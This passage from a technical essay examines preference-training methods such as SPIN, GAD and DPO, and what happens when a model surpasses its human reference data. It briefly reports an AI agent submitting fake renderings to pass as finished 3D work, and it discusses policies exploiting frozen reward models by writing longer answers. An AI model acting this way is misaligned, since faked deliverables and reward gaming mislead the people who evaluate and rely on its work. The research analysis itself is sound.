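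The quality of the human text matters at least as much as who judges it. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 written by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers who did not know the source of each story rated the AI stories 3.27 out of 5 for creativity and the human ones 3.16, a difference easily explained by chance. Of 11 qualities, only authenticity and elaboration differed significantly, and readers rated the AI stories higher on both. A model may match demonstrations from a forum well before it matches demonstrations from professional novelists.

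### Language models as judges

Language models can judge thousands of pairs cheaply, but they often favour machine-written text. In the 2025 experiment, Laurito and colleagues had five language models make the same choices as the human judges. When GPT-4 had written the machine version, it won this often:

| | Human judges | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
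| Films | 58% | 70% |

For products, a developer relying on the models' judgments would conclude that GPT-4 had long since surpassed its human reference data, while the human judges would conclude the opposite. The models could be right if they are responding to something useful that people miss, but Laurito and colleagues consider bias more likely because their blinded human judges saw no such advantage.

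Tutone and colleagues used a single open-weight model as the judge, and it gave all 100 AI stories full marks for creativity, so its scores couldn't be used to rank them. But model judges don't always favor model output. GPT-5 preferred the published poem to RARO's in three quarters of comparisons.

An obvious precaution is to use a judge from a different developer than the policy. In the data from Laurito and colleagues, this would barely have helped. Żatuchin estimated how much more often a model chose its own text than one would expect from that text's general appeal and the model's general liking for machine text. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The models shared a taste for machine writing, and any preference for their own was small by comparison. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and other studies that Żatuchin surveys do find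 that judges favour related models by 3 to 12 points. (Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.)

A better precaution is to have people judge a random subset of the pairs, then correct the model's result by the difference between its verdicts and theirs. Suppose a language model judges 5,000 pairs and picks the policy's answer in 62% of them. People judge 300 of those pairs and pick the policy's answer in 45%, while the model picks it in 60% of the same 300. The corrected estimate is 62 − 15 = 47%, which puts the policy slightly behind the reference data instead of well past it. The human subset still has to be large enough to keep its margin of error small, because that error carries over to the corrected estimate.

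This correction can go out of date quickly. The Center for AI Safety calibrated automated judges on older AI agents, then tested them on freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold, although they ranked the agents roughly correctly. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. A developer should therefore collect new human verdicts at each checkpoint, particularly if the policy has had a chance to learn what the automated judge scores highly.

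### Why other measurements don't answer the question

Developers already track several numbers during training, and it would be convenient if one of them showed when the policy had overtaken the data.

A discriminator can be accurate because the policy is worse than the data or because it is better. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on their excerpts, and it flagged 97% of the prompted models' texts, which the trained writers mostly disliked and the public mostly liked. After fine-tuning, the detector flagged only 3%, yet both groups preferred the AI's writing, so a low detection rate didn't mean parity with the human writing. Among the prompted texts, the trained writers were less likely to choose the excerpts that the detector found most machine-like, but that link weakened sharply after fine-tuning.

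A rising supervised loss on the demonstrations can mean that the policy is getting worse or that it is surpassing the human data, because the loss measures how well the policy predicts human text. In the three-answer example, the early policy, with a mean quality of 0.58, has a loss of 1.15. A perfect copy of the humans has the lowest possible loss, 0.95. The policy with a mean quality of 0.895 has a loss of 1.50 because it rarely gives the middling answer that humans favour. The loss also seems to be a weak guide to quality in real text. Tutone and colleagues compared readers' ratings of 11 qualities with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, as measured by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The strongest correlation was −0.23.

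The loss on imputed pairs is also a poor test of whether the model has passed its reference data. In SPIN, it starts each round at $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and falls as the policy learns to separate human data from model output, regardless of which is better.

Benchmark scores measure the quality of the policy but not of its reference data. SPIN's leaderboard average rose by five points, which showed that the model was improving, but not whether it had passed the UltraChat answers it was learning from, because those answers have no leaderboard score. Leading on benchmarks also doesn't guarantee that a model beats a particular group of people at their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of general capabilities.

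A developer who runs a verifier on the demonstrations as well as the policy's outputs can compare them without a judge. If the human's program fails its unit tests and the policy's passes, the imputed label favoring the human's program is wrong, at least about correctness. If both programs pass or both fail, the pair counts as a tie.

### Where models stand

Models overtook some reference data years ago. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used human comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Longer summaries had an advantage, but after an adjustment for length, people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries about 65% of the time. A training signal that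 always marked the reference as better would have been wrong for most of those pairs.

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reached a similar point with general chat answers while developing *Llama 2*. They compared 180 answers written by annotators with samples from their fine-tuned model and were surprised that the samples were often competitive. They then moved more of their annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. They also noted that the skill of the best annotators limits a model that learns only from written answers, and that the model learns to imitate the badly written ones too.

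Models have been slower to match professionals on long projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analyses, and the work a professional delivered for each. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. Raters compare an AI agent's work with the professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which they judge its work at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

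Part of the increase comes from the setup around the model. In July, a separate critic repeatedly inspected the agents' work and sent it back for changes, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. The same model answering once, as in a typical training run, would probably do worse. A developer should therefore measure the model in the same setup that produces its training samples.

Raters grade the agent's work as worse than the professional's, as good, or better. The index's score combines the last two grades, so 41.3% is an upper limit on the share of projects for which the label "the human's work is better" reverses the true order. The raters also know which work is the professional's, which may count against the agent, as it did for the poems.

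Mazeika and colleagues report that raters agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because only 2.5% of projects passed. Two raters who passed projects at random at that rate would agree 95% of the time. At today's pass rate of 41.3%, random agreement would be about 51%, so a similar figure would be much stronger evidence.

Suppose a training method used the professionals' work as demonstrations and labeled it better than the model's on every project. Out of 1,000 projects, that label would have lacked support on 25 when the comparison was with the best agent of October 2025, and on 413 when it was with Fable 5.2. The labels would still be right for the other 587, but they would greatly overstate the professionals' lead over Fable 5.2. Even if all 413 counted as wins for Fable 5.2, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the real verdicts would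 put the professionals ahead by only about 0.35 points on average. Fitted to the assumed labels, it could put them much further ahead.

The damage would also be uneven. In a hypothetical split, the model might match or beat the professional on 75% of the projects in one half and 7.6% in the other, which averages to 41.3%. The labels would then be right for only 25% of the first half but 92% of the second, where the model still has much to learn from the professionals.

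## What experiments show when the model catches up

If the theory is right, a policy that already outperforms its reference data should get worse when a developer keeps training it on imputed labels. Most published experiments address this only incidentally, because they were designed to improve a weak model. The most informative one, from 2018, uses video games, where the score shows directly whether the agent has overtaken the human.

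### Human play as the preferred side in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues first trained each agent to copy an expert game tester, then let it play and cut clips from these first games. In the runs with automatic labels, a program that knew the true game score made the ordinary comparisons, so these contained no human error. In these runs, the researchers also counted the expert's clips as better than those from the agent's first games. Later comparisons involved only the agent's own clips. A reward model learned from all the pairs, and the agent learned from the reward model.

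| Game | Expert's average score | Agent's score with automatic labels | Effect of the automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | helped |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | helped |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | helped |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | hurt |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | not significant |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | not significant |

In the other three games the agent also stayed below the expert, and the labels made no significant difference.

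The three games where the labels helped all require long exploration before the player scores. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, most pairs of clips contain no points, so comparing them by score gives a tie. The automatic labels probably helped because they at least favoured the places the expert went.

In Breakout, the best strategy is to knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. The expert never did this, and Ibarz and colleagues blame the expert's weak play for the harm. The theory predicts this, but the evidence is thin. They ran each condition three times, and Breakout scores depended heavily on whether an agent happened to discover the tunnel. Agents also overtook the expert in Enduro and Pong, where the labels did no clear damage.

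The demonstrations did hurt Enduro agents, but for a different reason. The agent's own training included a term that kept the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. Like the automatic labels, this term assumed that the human data was better, but it stayed in force until training ended. Agents that never saw the demonstrations scored about 1,600, compared with 1,200 for agents that had both the demonstrations and the automatic labels. Extra comparisons raised the score only for agents without demonstrations. Phasing out the margin term during training improved results in Enduro but worsened them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

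The automatic labels were safer because they compared the expert's play with the agent's first attempts, which remain worse however good the agent later becomes. Their share also fell as ordinary comparisons were added. With the full schedule, they made up 1,000 of the first 1,500 pairs, but only 1,000 of 7,800 (13%) by the end. Had Ibarz and colleagues also paired every later clip with the expert's play, two thirds of all pairs would have favoured the expert throughout, and many of those labels would have been wrong in Breakout, Enduro and Pong.

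It is less clear why such limited labels hurt in Breakout at all. The reward model may have learned to give high rewards to screens typical of the expert's play, and a screen with the ball behind the wall doesn't look like those. Ibarz and colleagues didn't test this.

### Later rounds of self-play

The best-documented sign of trouble in language models is that SPIN's scores peak and then fall. Two papers by Wang and colleagues, largely the same team, each ran five rounds of SPIN. *SPACE* started from Mistral-7B, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* started from Zephyr-7B. Both used 50,000 chosen answers from UltraChat and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks, though not the same ten. Each paper also proposes a replacement for SPIN, called SPACE in the first and T-SPIN in the second.

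| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SPIN peaked in the third round in both papers, and by the fifth it had lost 0.76 points on Mistral-7B and 0.52 on Zephyr-7B. Most of the Mistral-7B loss comes from the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where the score fell from 40.3% to 34.7%. But the GSM8K score was already fluctuating before the peak, dropping 5.4 points in the second round and rising 7.4 in the third. On Zephyr-7B, scores for knowledge and reasoning mostly fell after the third round, while the score for following instructions rose from 14.5% to 22.9%.

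The results in *SPACE* for the two variants with other pairwise losses are less clear. One variant's average stayed between 48.1 and 48.5 in all five rounds. The other's fell from 49.33 in the second round to 48.52 in the fourth, then apparently recovered to 49.36. That recovery depends on a score of 39.40 on one benchmark where its earlier scores were all near 30. If 39.40 is a misprint for 29.40, the last average is 48.36 and the decline continued.

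Both papers blame the shrinking gap between the dataset's answers and the model's. To keep a signal when the gap closes, the SPACE loss scores each answer separately. With $s(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since the last round, and equal numbers of dataset answers $y$ and samples $y'$, it is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s(y))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-s(y'))\big].$$

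If the two answers are identical, this loss is lowest at $s = 0$, so it keeps the answer's probability unchanged. It also discourages the policy from making both answers less likely. SPIN's loss allows both to become less likely, and in the first round the dataset's answers did. The gap between the two scores widened only because the samples' probabilities fell faster.

T-SPIN adds a second comparison to maintain a gap between preferred and rejected samples. This comparison ranks a sample from the current model above one from the starting model, much like DITTO's checkpoint pairs. T-SPIN also removes the frozen model from the loss.

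Overtaking the dataset's answers probably did not cause SPIN's decline. SPACE trained on dataset answers from the same source, treated them as the preferred answers in every round, and reached 52.43, three points above SPIN's best. Training towards those answers could therefore still improve a model that was already better than SPIN's. SPIN's policy may not have matched the data either. In the second round on Zephyr-7B, it still assigned lower probability to the dataset's answers than to its own samples. A policy that matched the data would have given both the same log-probability on average.

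A vanishing gap doesn't fully explain the fall either. When Wang and colleagues removed the second comparison from T-SPIN, the remaining loss had the same shrinking gap as SPIN's. The average then climbed more slowly, but it levelled off at 41.8 instead of falling after its peak. Like the full T-SPIN, this version lacked SPIN's frozen model, which may be why the average didn't fall.

Wang and colleagues prove that the SPACE loss, like the SPIN loss, is lowest when the policy matches the data distribution. Making self-play more stable therefore wouldn't protect a policy that is better than its data, and would probably remove its advantage more reliably.

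### A student that scored above its teacher

GAD provides the most direct claim that a language model caught up with its reference data while training on imputed labels. Chi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter student scored 0.4 points higher than its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, even though the labels favoured the teacher's answers throughout. If the student really was better by the end, training on those labels had not yet brought it back down to the teacher's level.

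The lead is tiny, though. GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then rated that answer and the model's out of 10. The score is the model's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means a tie with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gave its own answer an 8, the teacher's score of 51.7 would correspond to a rating of about 8.56, and the student's 52.1 to about 8.70. On one of the other test sets, the student scored 50.0 before any distillation and GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9. A judge that rates those two models about equal is poorly suited to detecting when one overtakes the other.

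Length may explain the rest. The trained student's answers averaged 439 tokens on the main test set, a third more than the teacher's 329, and the judge's instructions listed level of detail among the qualities to rate. Chi and colleagues also had people compare the GAD students' answers with those from other versions of the same students, but not with the teacher's.

Reporting the best-scoring checkpoint is a bigger problem for studying what happens when a student overtakes its teacher. If the student passed its teacher and then got worse, as the theory predicts, the reported score would come from the peak and leave out the decline.

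How good GAD students appear depends on the judge. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) repeated GAD with a 7-billion-parameter student and had three judges score the same answers. On the main test set, the student scored 49.1, 44.6 and 39.6. The highest score suggests near parity with the reference answers, and the lowest suggests a large deficit. The 9.5-point spread is more than 20 times the 14-billion-parameter student's lead over its teacher.

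Ma and colleagues also measured how often the discriminator could identify the teacher's answer in fresh pairs. Its accuracy averaged 89% over 748 updates, so the student's answers usually remained recognisable. This accuracy doesn't measure which answers were better, but it shows that the two distributions were still far from matching when training stopped. The theory's prediction for a fully trained student therefore doesn't yet apply to GAD.

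### Rejecting only the student's first answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from SPIN's, followed up on GAD with *SODA*, a method that uses much the same precaution as the Atari experiment. It pairs the teacher's answers with answers the student wrote before any training, briefly fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers, and then applies DPO to the fixed pairs. With students of 3 to 8 billion parameters, SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained about ten times as fast.

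They also tried replacing the rejected answers with fresh ones partway through training:

| Student | First answers only | Refreshed at step 100 | Refreshed at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 49.2 | 48.5 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 49.1 | 48.1 | 47.4 |

Chen and colleagues argue that the fresh answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, which weakened the signal. An increase in wrong labels could produce this pattern, even though both students still scored below the teacher's 51.7, but nobody compared the answers to count the wrong labels. Refreshing at step 200 also leaves less time to learn from the new pairs than refreshing at step 100. The result differs from those of SPIN and DITTO, where fresh samples helped.

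Chen and colleagues expect their premise to hold for small students but to weaken for students of around 72 billion parameters or more, whose answers may already compete with the teacher's before training. They did not test students of that size.

### Instability and overfitting without overtaking

Adversarial training can go wrong for reasons unrelated to which answers are better. GAD's discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, but the student learns from differences among its own eight answers to a prompt. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that if the average score of the student's answers is fixed, the discriminator's loss is lowest when they all score the same.

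For example, suppose the teacher's answer scores 0 and two student answers score −1 each. The average loss is 0.31. If the student answers score 0 and −2 instead, their average score is unchanged but the average loss rises to 0.41. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the discriminator to flatten the score differences between student answers, which the student needs in order to learn. GAD then divides each answer's reward by the spread within its group, so when the spread is very small, noise can determine which answers the student learns to favour.

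Cui and colleagues found that the share of groups with an unusually small spread barely changed during GAD training: it was 8.6% early, 8.7% in the middle and 8.5% late. The share should have grown if the student's progress towards the teacher were causing the small spreads. Changing the discriminator's loss cut the share to under 2%, and the changed method still labelled every teacher answer as better.

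Ma and colleagues reduced another kind of instability by taking half of each discriminator batch from earlier comparisons. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. The gain probably came from a steadier discriminator, whose accuracy fell below chance once during training instead of six times. Older student answers could also help in principle, because "worse" is more often the right label for them, but the pool held only about the last 16 training steps, during which the student can't have changed much.

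A student trained with GAD can also stall far below its teacher. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GAD to train a 4-billion-parameter student on competition mathematics, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. The student's accuracy on 2024 AIME problems rose only from 24.2% to 27.5%, but it reached 62.5% when GPT-5.2 graded the student's answers directly instead. GAD's discriminator gives a score without reasoning first, so it may have been unable to check the mathematics.

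Hong and colleagues also tested whether a teacher model gives correct solutions higher probability. On a fixed set of answers to AIME problems, the teacher gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. So a signal based on likelihood can favour wrong answers even when the student is still much weaker than the teacher.

Overfitting is a separate risk because the preferred answers never change. In five rounds of two passes each, SPIN trains the model on every dataset answer ten times. But SPACE kept improving over the same number of passes, so repetition alone can't explain SPIN's decline.

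Exploiting a frozen reward, as the GAD and PARED policies did by writing longer answers, is a separate problem. Ibarz and colleagues saw the same failure when they froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. Agents had never overtaken the expert in those games, so this kind of collapse doesn't show that the human data has become worse than the model's output.

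### Reference answers that were better by design

Almost all of the language experiments use a stronger model's answers as the reference data. SPACE and T-SPIN train 7-billion-parameter models on dialogues generated with ChatGPT. GAD and its follow-ups use GPT-5-Chat or GPT-5.2 to teach student models with at most 14 billion parameters. PARED and two of RARO's three tasks have the same design. The assumption that the reference answers are better than the model's own was therefore true on average at the start of training, and usually at the end as well.

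This makes sense for distillation, which aims to bring a small model closer to a large one. But the successes in these experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the model already outperforms the people who wrote the reference answers. The failures don't provide much either, since most occurred while the reference was still better.

Breakout is the only example here in which a policy clearly ended up better than its reference data and the imputed labels also seem to have lowered its score. The reasons to expect harm once a model overtakes its reference data are therefore mainly mathematical, and the mathematics is a poor guide to how far real training moves a policy. A model might lose most of its advantage in one round of training or show barely noticeable change over several.

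### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies starts from a policy known to be better than its reference data. To test this case, researchers would need to vary the quality of the reference answers while keeping everything else about them the same.

Mathematics problems with known answers would work well. Suppose the policy solves 80% of them. A second model writes many solutions to each problem, and a researcher uses a verifier to assemble three reference sets from those solutions, with 50%, 80% and 95% correct. Since one model wrote all three sets, their style should be similar. If the policy's mistakes are independent of the reference set's, the imputed labels would start out like this:

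| Correct answers in the reference set | Right labels | Wrong labels | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 68% |
| 95% | 19% | 4% | 77% |

The researcher would then train copies of the policy on each set with identical settings and several random seeds, and report accuracy at every checkpoint rather than only the best one. If the theory describes real training, accuracy should drift towards 50% with the first set, stay near 80% with the second and rise with the third. Instability would cause similar swings with all three. Overfitting would be easiest to see with the third set, where accuracy would fall on new problems but not on the training problems. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy figure would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a modest decline would be detectable.

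To test the labels, one more run would use the worst reference set but swap "chosen" and "rejected" in every pair where the verifier shows that the imputed label is wrong. If accuracy falls with the imputed labels and rises with the corrected ones, the wrong labels caused the drop, because both runs use the same texts and loss. The researcher should repeat the comparison with SPIN, SPACE and a GAD-style discriminator, since wrong labels could affect each at a different speed.

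A smaller version of the experiment needs only the Atari setup from 2018. The researcher would keep pairing the agent's clips with the expert's throughout training, instead of stopping after the first games, and check whether scores in Breakout, Enduro and Pong fall back towards the expert's. The researcher would also have to keep the demonstrations out of the agent's own training, because in Enduro they hold the agent back even without the extra labels.

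## Filtering, relabelling and revising the pairs

Once a developer knows that many imputed labels are wrong, the simplest response is to keep the training method and fix the pairs. How to fix a pair depends on what is wrong with it.

Suppose the model's usual answer to a prompt deserves 9 out of 10. In one pair, the chosen answer deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. The label is right, but the chosen answer is a *weak winner*, worse than what the model normally writes. In another pair, the chosen answer deserves 8 and the rejected one 9, so the label is *reversed*.

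SPIN always uses the policy's own sample as the rejected answer. Once the policy writes much better answers than its data contains, most SPIN pairs that aren't ties therefore have reversed labels. A pair can have a correct label but a weak chosen answer when the policy happens to write a poor sample, or when the rejected answer comes from an older checkpoint or a weaker model.

### What a weak winner can still teach

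A model can learn from a preference pair even when both answers are worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using the number of bold headings in an answer as a toy measure of quality. Their 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 headings. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. When they swapped the labels, the average fell to 1.1. DPO taught the model the direction of the difference between the answers, and the model went far beyond either one.

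They then tested general quality with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its weaker 3-billion-parameter sibling. Both answered the same 50,000 prompts.

| Training of the larger model | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuning on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the smaller model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

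The last row comes close to the experiment proposed at the end of the previous section. The chosen answers all come from a source clearly worse than the policy (the smaller model averages 57.8), and the policy's score drops, as the theory predicts. But it drops by only 0.7 points, less than after fine-tuning on the model's own answers. This was a single round of training on fixed pairs, and repeated rounds with fresh samples could do more damage.

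A developer who discarded every preference pair whose chosen answer came from a weaker model than the one being trained would lose useful data. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned model that averages 57.2 on eleven benchmarks, to prefer answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model over those from an even smaller one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averages only 45.8, but the training raised Tülu's average to 59.3. When the chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model about as good as Tülu, the average rose to 63.4. That is slightly above the 63.0 from Tülu's official preference data, in which GPT-4o had judged answers from much larger models.

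### Dropping pairs

Filtered DPO, which Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, discards weak winners as the policy improves. A reward model first learns from the preference pairs. Before each pass over the data, three things then happen:

1. The policy writes a new answer to every prompt.
2. The reward model scores that answer and the pair's chosen answer.
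3. If the new answer scores higher, the pair leaves the dataset for good.

Morimura and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept the original answers for a quarter of the data and had the starting model write the rest. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, and these were the win rates:

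| Dialogues | DPO | Filtered DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | 89.1% | 94.4% |

Two people compared the methods on 50 helpfulness prompts and 50 harmlessness prompts. They preferred filtered DPO in 66% of their helpfulness judgments and 60% of their harmlessness judgments. In another test, filtered DPO trained on an equal mix of better and worse pairs did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on only the better pairs.

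These experiments provide little evidence about reversed labels, because a large reward model had compared the answers and assigned the labels. Morimura and colleagues also argue that rejecting a good answer does little harm, since the model can give many other good answers instead. This is plausible when the mistakes are scattered, but imputed labels systematically reject the policy's good answers, so training can also suppress whatever those answers have in common with the other good ones.

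### How accurate the judge must be

To filter out reversed labels, a developer can have a judge compare the two answers in each pair and drop the pair if the judge prefers the policy's. In the three-answer example, 61 of every 100 imputed labels are wrong, 9 are right and 30 are ties. A judge that is correct on 80% of the untied pairs keeps 20% of the wrong labels (12.2) and 80% of the right ones (7.2), so most of the surviving untied labels are still wrong.

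For the right labels to equal the wrong ones, the judge's accuracy $a$ has to satisfy

$$61(1-a) = 9a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{61}{70} \approx 87\%.$$

In general, the judge's accuracy has to exceed the share of wrong labels among the untied pairs. A poor judge is enough while the policy is weak, but the filter needs an increasingly accurate judge as the policy improves, and the answers probably also become harder to judge.

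An accuracy of 87% is hard to reach. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Its accuracy may be higher, since annotators make mistakes too, but a judge that was 65% accurate would leave 21.4 wrong labels for every 5.9 right ones. The calculation also assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions, which is doubtful given the known biases of model judges.

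Filtered DPO as published would do worse at first, because it compares the chosen answer with a new sample rather than with the rejected answer. If the new sample is worse than the rejected answer, a reversed pair can survive. In the example, even a perfect reward model would leave about 14 wrong labels and 7 right ones after the first pass. A second pass with new samples from the same policy would reduce that to about 4 wrong and 6 right. For imputed pairs, comparing the two answers already in the pair makes more sense, and it avoids generating another one.

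A fixed quality standard is simpler. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), a paper on safety training, describes two filters: one drops a pair if the chosen answer's risk score is above a set limit, and the other drops it if the two answers' risk scores are too close. The first removes pairs whose chosen answer is unsafe, but its limit doesn't get stricter as the policy improves. The second depends only on the size of the gap, so it would keep a reversed pair if the gap were large. A developer with imputed labels would also have to check which answer scored better.

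### Relabelling the pairs

The same judge is far more useful if the developer swaps the labels it disagrees with instead of dropping those pairs. Out of 100 pairs in the example, the two approaches leave:

| Judge's accuracy | Dropping: right / wrong | Relabelling: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5.9 / 21.4 | 45.5 / 24.5 |
| 80% | 7.2 / 12.2 | 56.0 / 14.0 |
| 87% | 7.8 / 7.9 | 60.9 / 9.1 |
| 95% | 8.6 / 3.1 | 66.5 / 3.5 |

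Relabelling relies only on the judge and ignores which response a human wrote, so its labels are right more often than wrong if the judge's accuracy is above 50%. Filtering keeps only the pairs on which the judge agrees with the imputed label. By this stage the imputed label is usually wrong, so most of the agreement comes from the judge's mistakes.

Relabelling gains little if a response's source is still a good guide to its quality. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, its labels matched 80.5% of those they had assigned by model size. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels.

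Neither repair fully solves a problem that affects even correct labels. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a dataset in which one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. If a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the first model's answers and $p_r$ of the second's, then guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

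$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

In the earlier discriminator example, the guess based on the closing question (90% against 10%) is right 90% of the time. Collecting more data from the same two writers doesn't change this.

Curci and colleagues found evidence that such shortcuts matter in practice. Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on a preference dataset of answers from many models, ranked by a judge, raised its average score by 4.80 points. When a larger model rewrote all the chosen answers and a smaller one rewrote all the rejected answers, the average change across several such pairs of models was −0.14 points. In one dataset, a simple classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected answers perfectly by their formatting. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge gave better results than using a fixed pair for three of the four models trained, but the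 gains were still well below those from the judged data. These results are less encouraging than Geng and colleagues', though the two teams used different models and prompts.

Filtering imputed pairs leaves the demonstration on the chosen side of every remaining pair, so an answer's source still predicts its label. Relabelling every pair correctly in the three-answer example would put the policy's answer on the chosen side in 61 of 70 untied pairs, so training could teach the policy to avoid the demonstrations' style. If the policy writes both answers in each pair, the source can't predict the label.

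verl, a software library for reinforcement learning on language models, takes this approach in its version of SPIN. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), the current model writes several answers to each mathematics problem, and a rule-based check picks a better and a worse one. The model then trains on that pair with the DPO loss, and the developer can update the frozen model periodically.

The recipe keeps SPIN's repeated rounds, fresh samples and comparison with an earlier version of the model. It replaces the dataset's answers as the chosen responses, and so drops the assumption that those answers are better than the model's. The developers of verl present this as the changing target that SPIN's creators had suggested for overcoming the performance limit of a fixed dataset.

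The pairs are now limited to problems the model solves at least occasionally. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, eight samples will all be wrong 92% of the time. None will then pass the check, so the pair will lack the correct chosen answer that a human solution would have supplied.

When no rule can check the answers, a reward model can rank the policy's samples. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends pairing a chosen answer that scores at least about two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected answer well below it. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs whose rejected answer scored one standard deviation above the mean gave a win rate of 34.63%, much lower than with wider gaps. The reward model should also rank pairs more reliably when the gap is wide. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that using better models to write the answers in its preference data didn't improve training,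 probably because the rejected answers had become nearly as good as the chosen ones.

### Controlling where the chosen answer moves

Minimising DPO's loss, like SPIN's, only requires widening the gap between the two answers, so training can raise or lower the chosen answer's probability. Whether it should rise depends on whether the chosen answer is better than what the model usually writes.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give an example of how common weak winners can be. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and about 80% of the winning answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, came from models with lower ratings than that one. (The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers.)

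Their method, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), lets the developer choose the direction. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers since training began, multiplied by $\beta$. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

APO-zero raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits chosen answers that are better than the model's own. APO-down is meant for chosen answers that are worse. Its loss has one term that lowers the chosen answer and another that widens the gap between the two answers. At the start, their effects on the chosen answer cancel, so only the rejected answer falls. As the gap grows, the second term's effect weakens and the chosen answer begins to fall too. The net push on the chosen answer reaches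 zero once the rejected answer has fallen twice as far.

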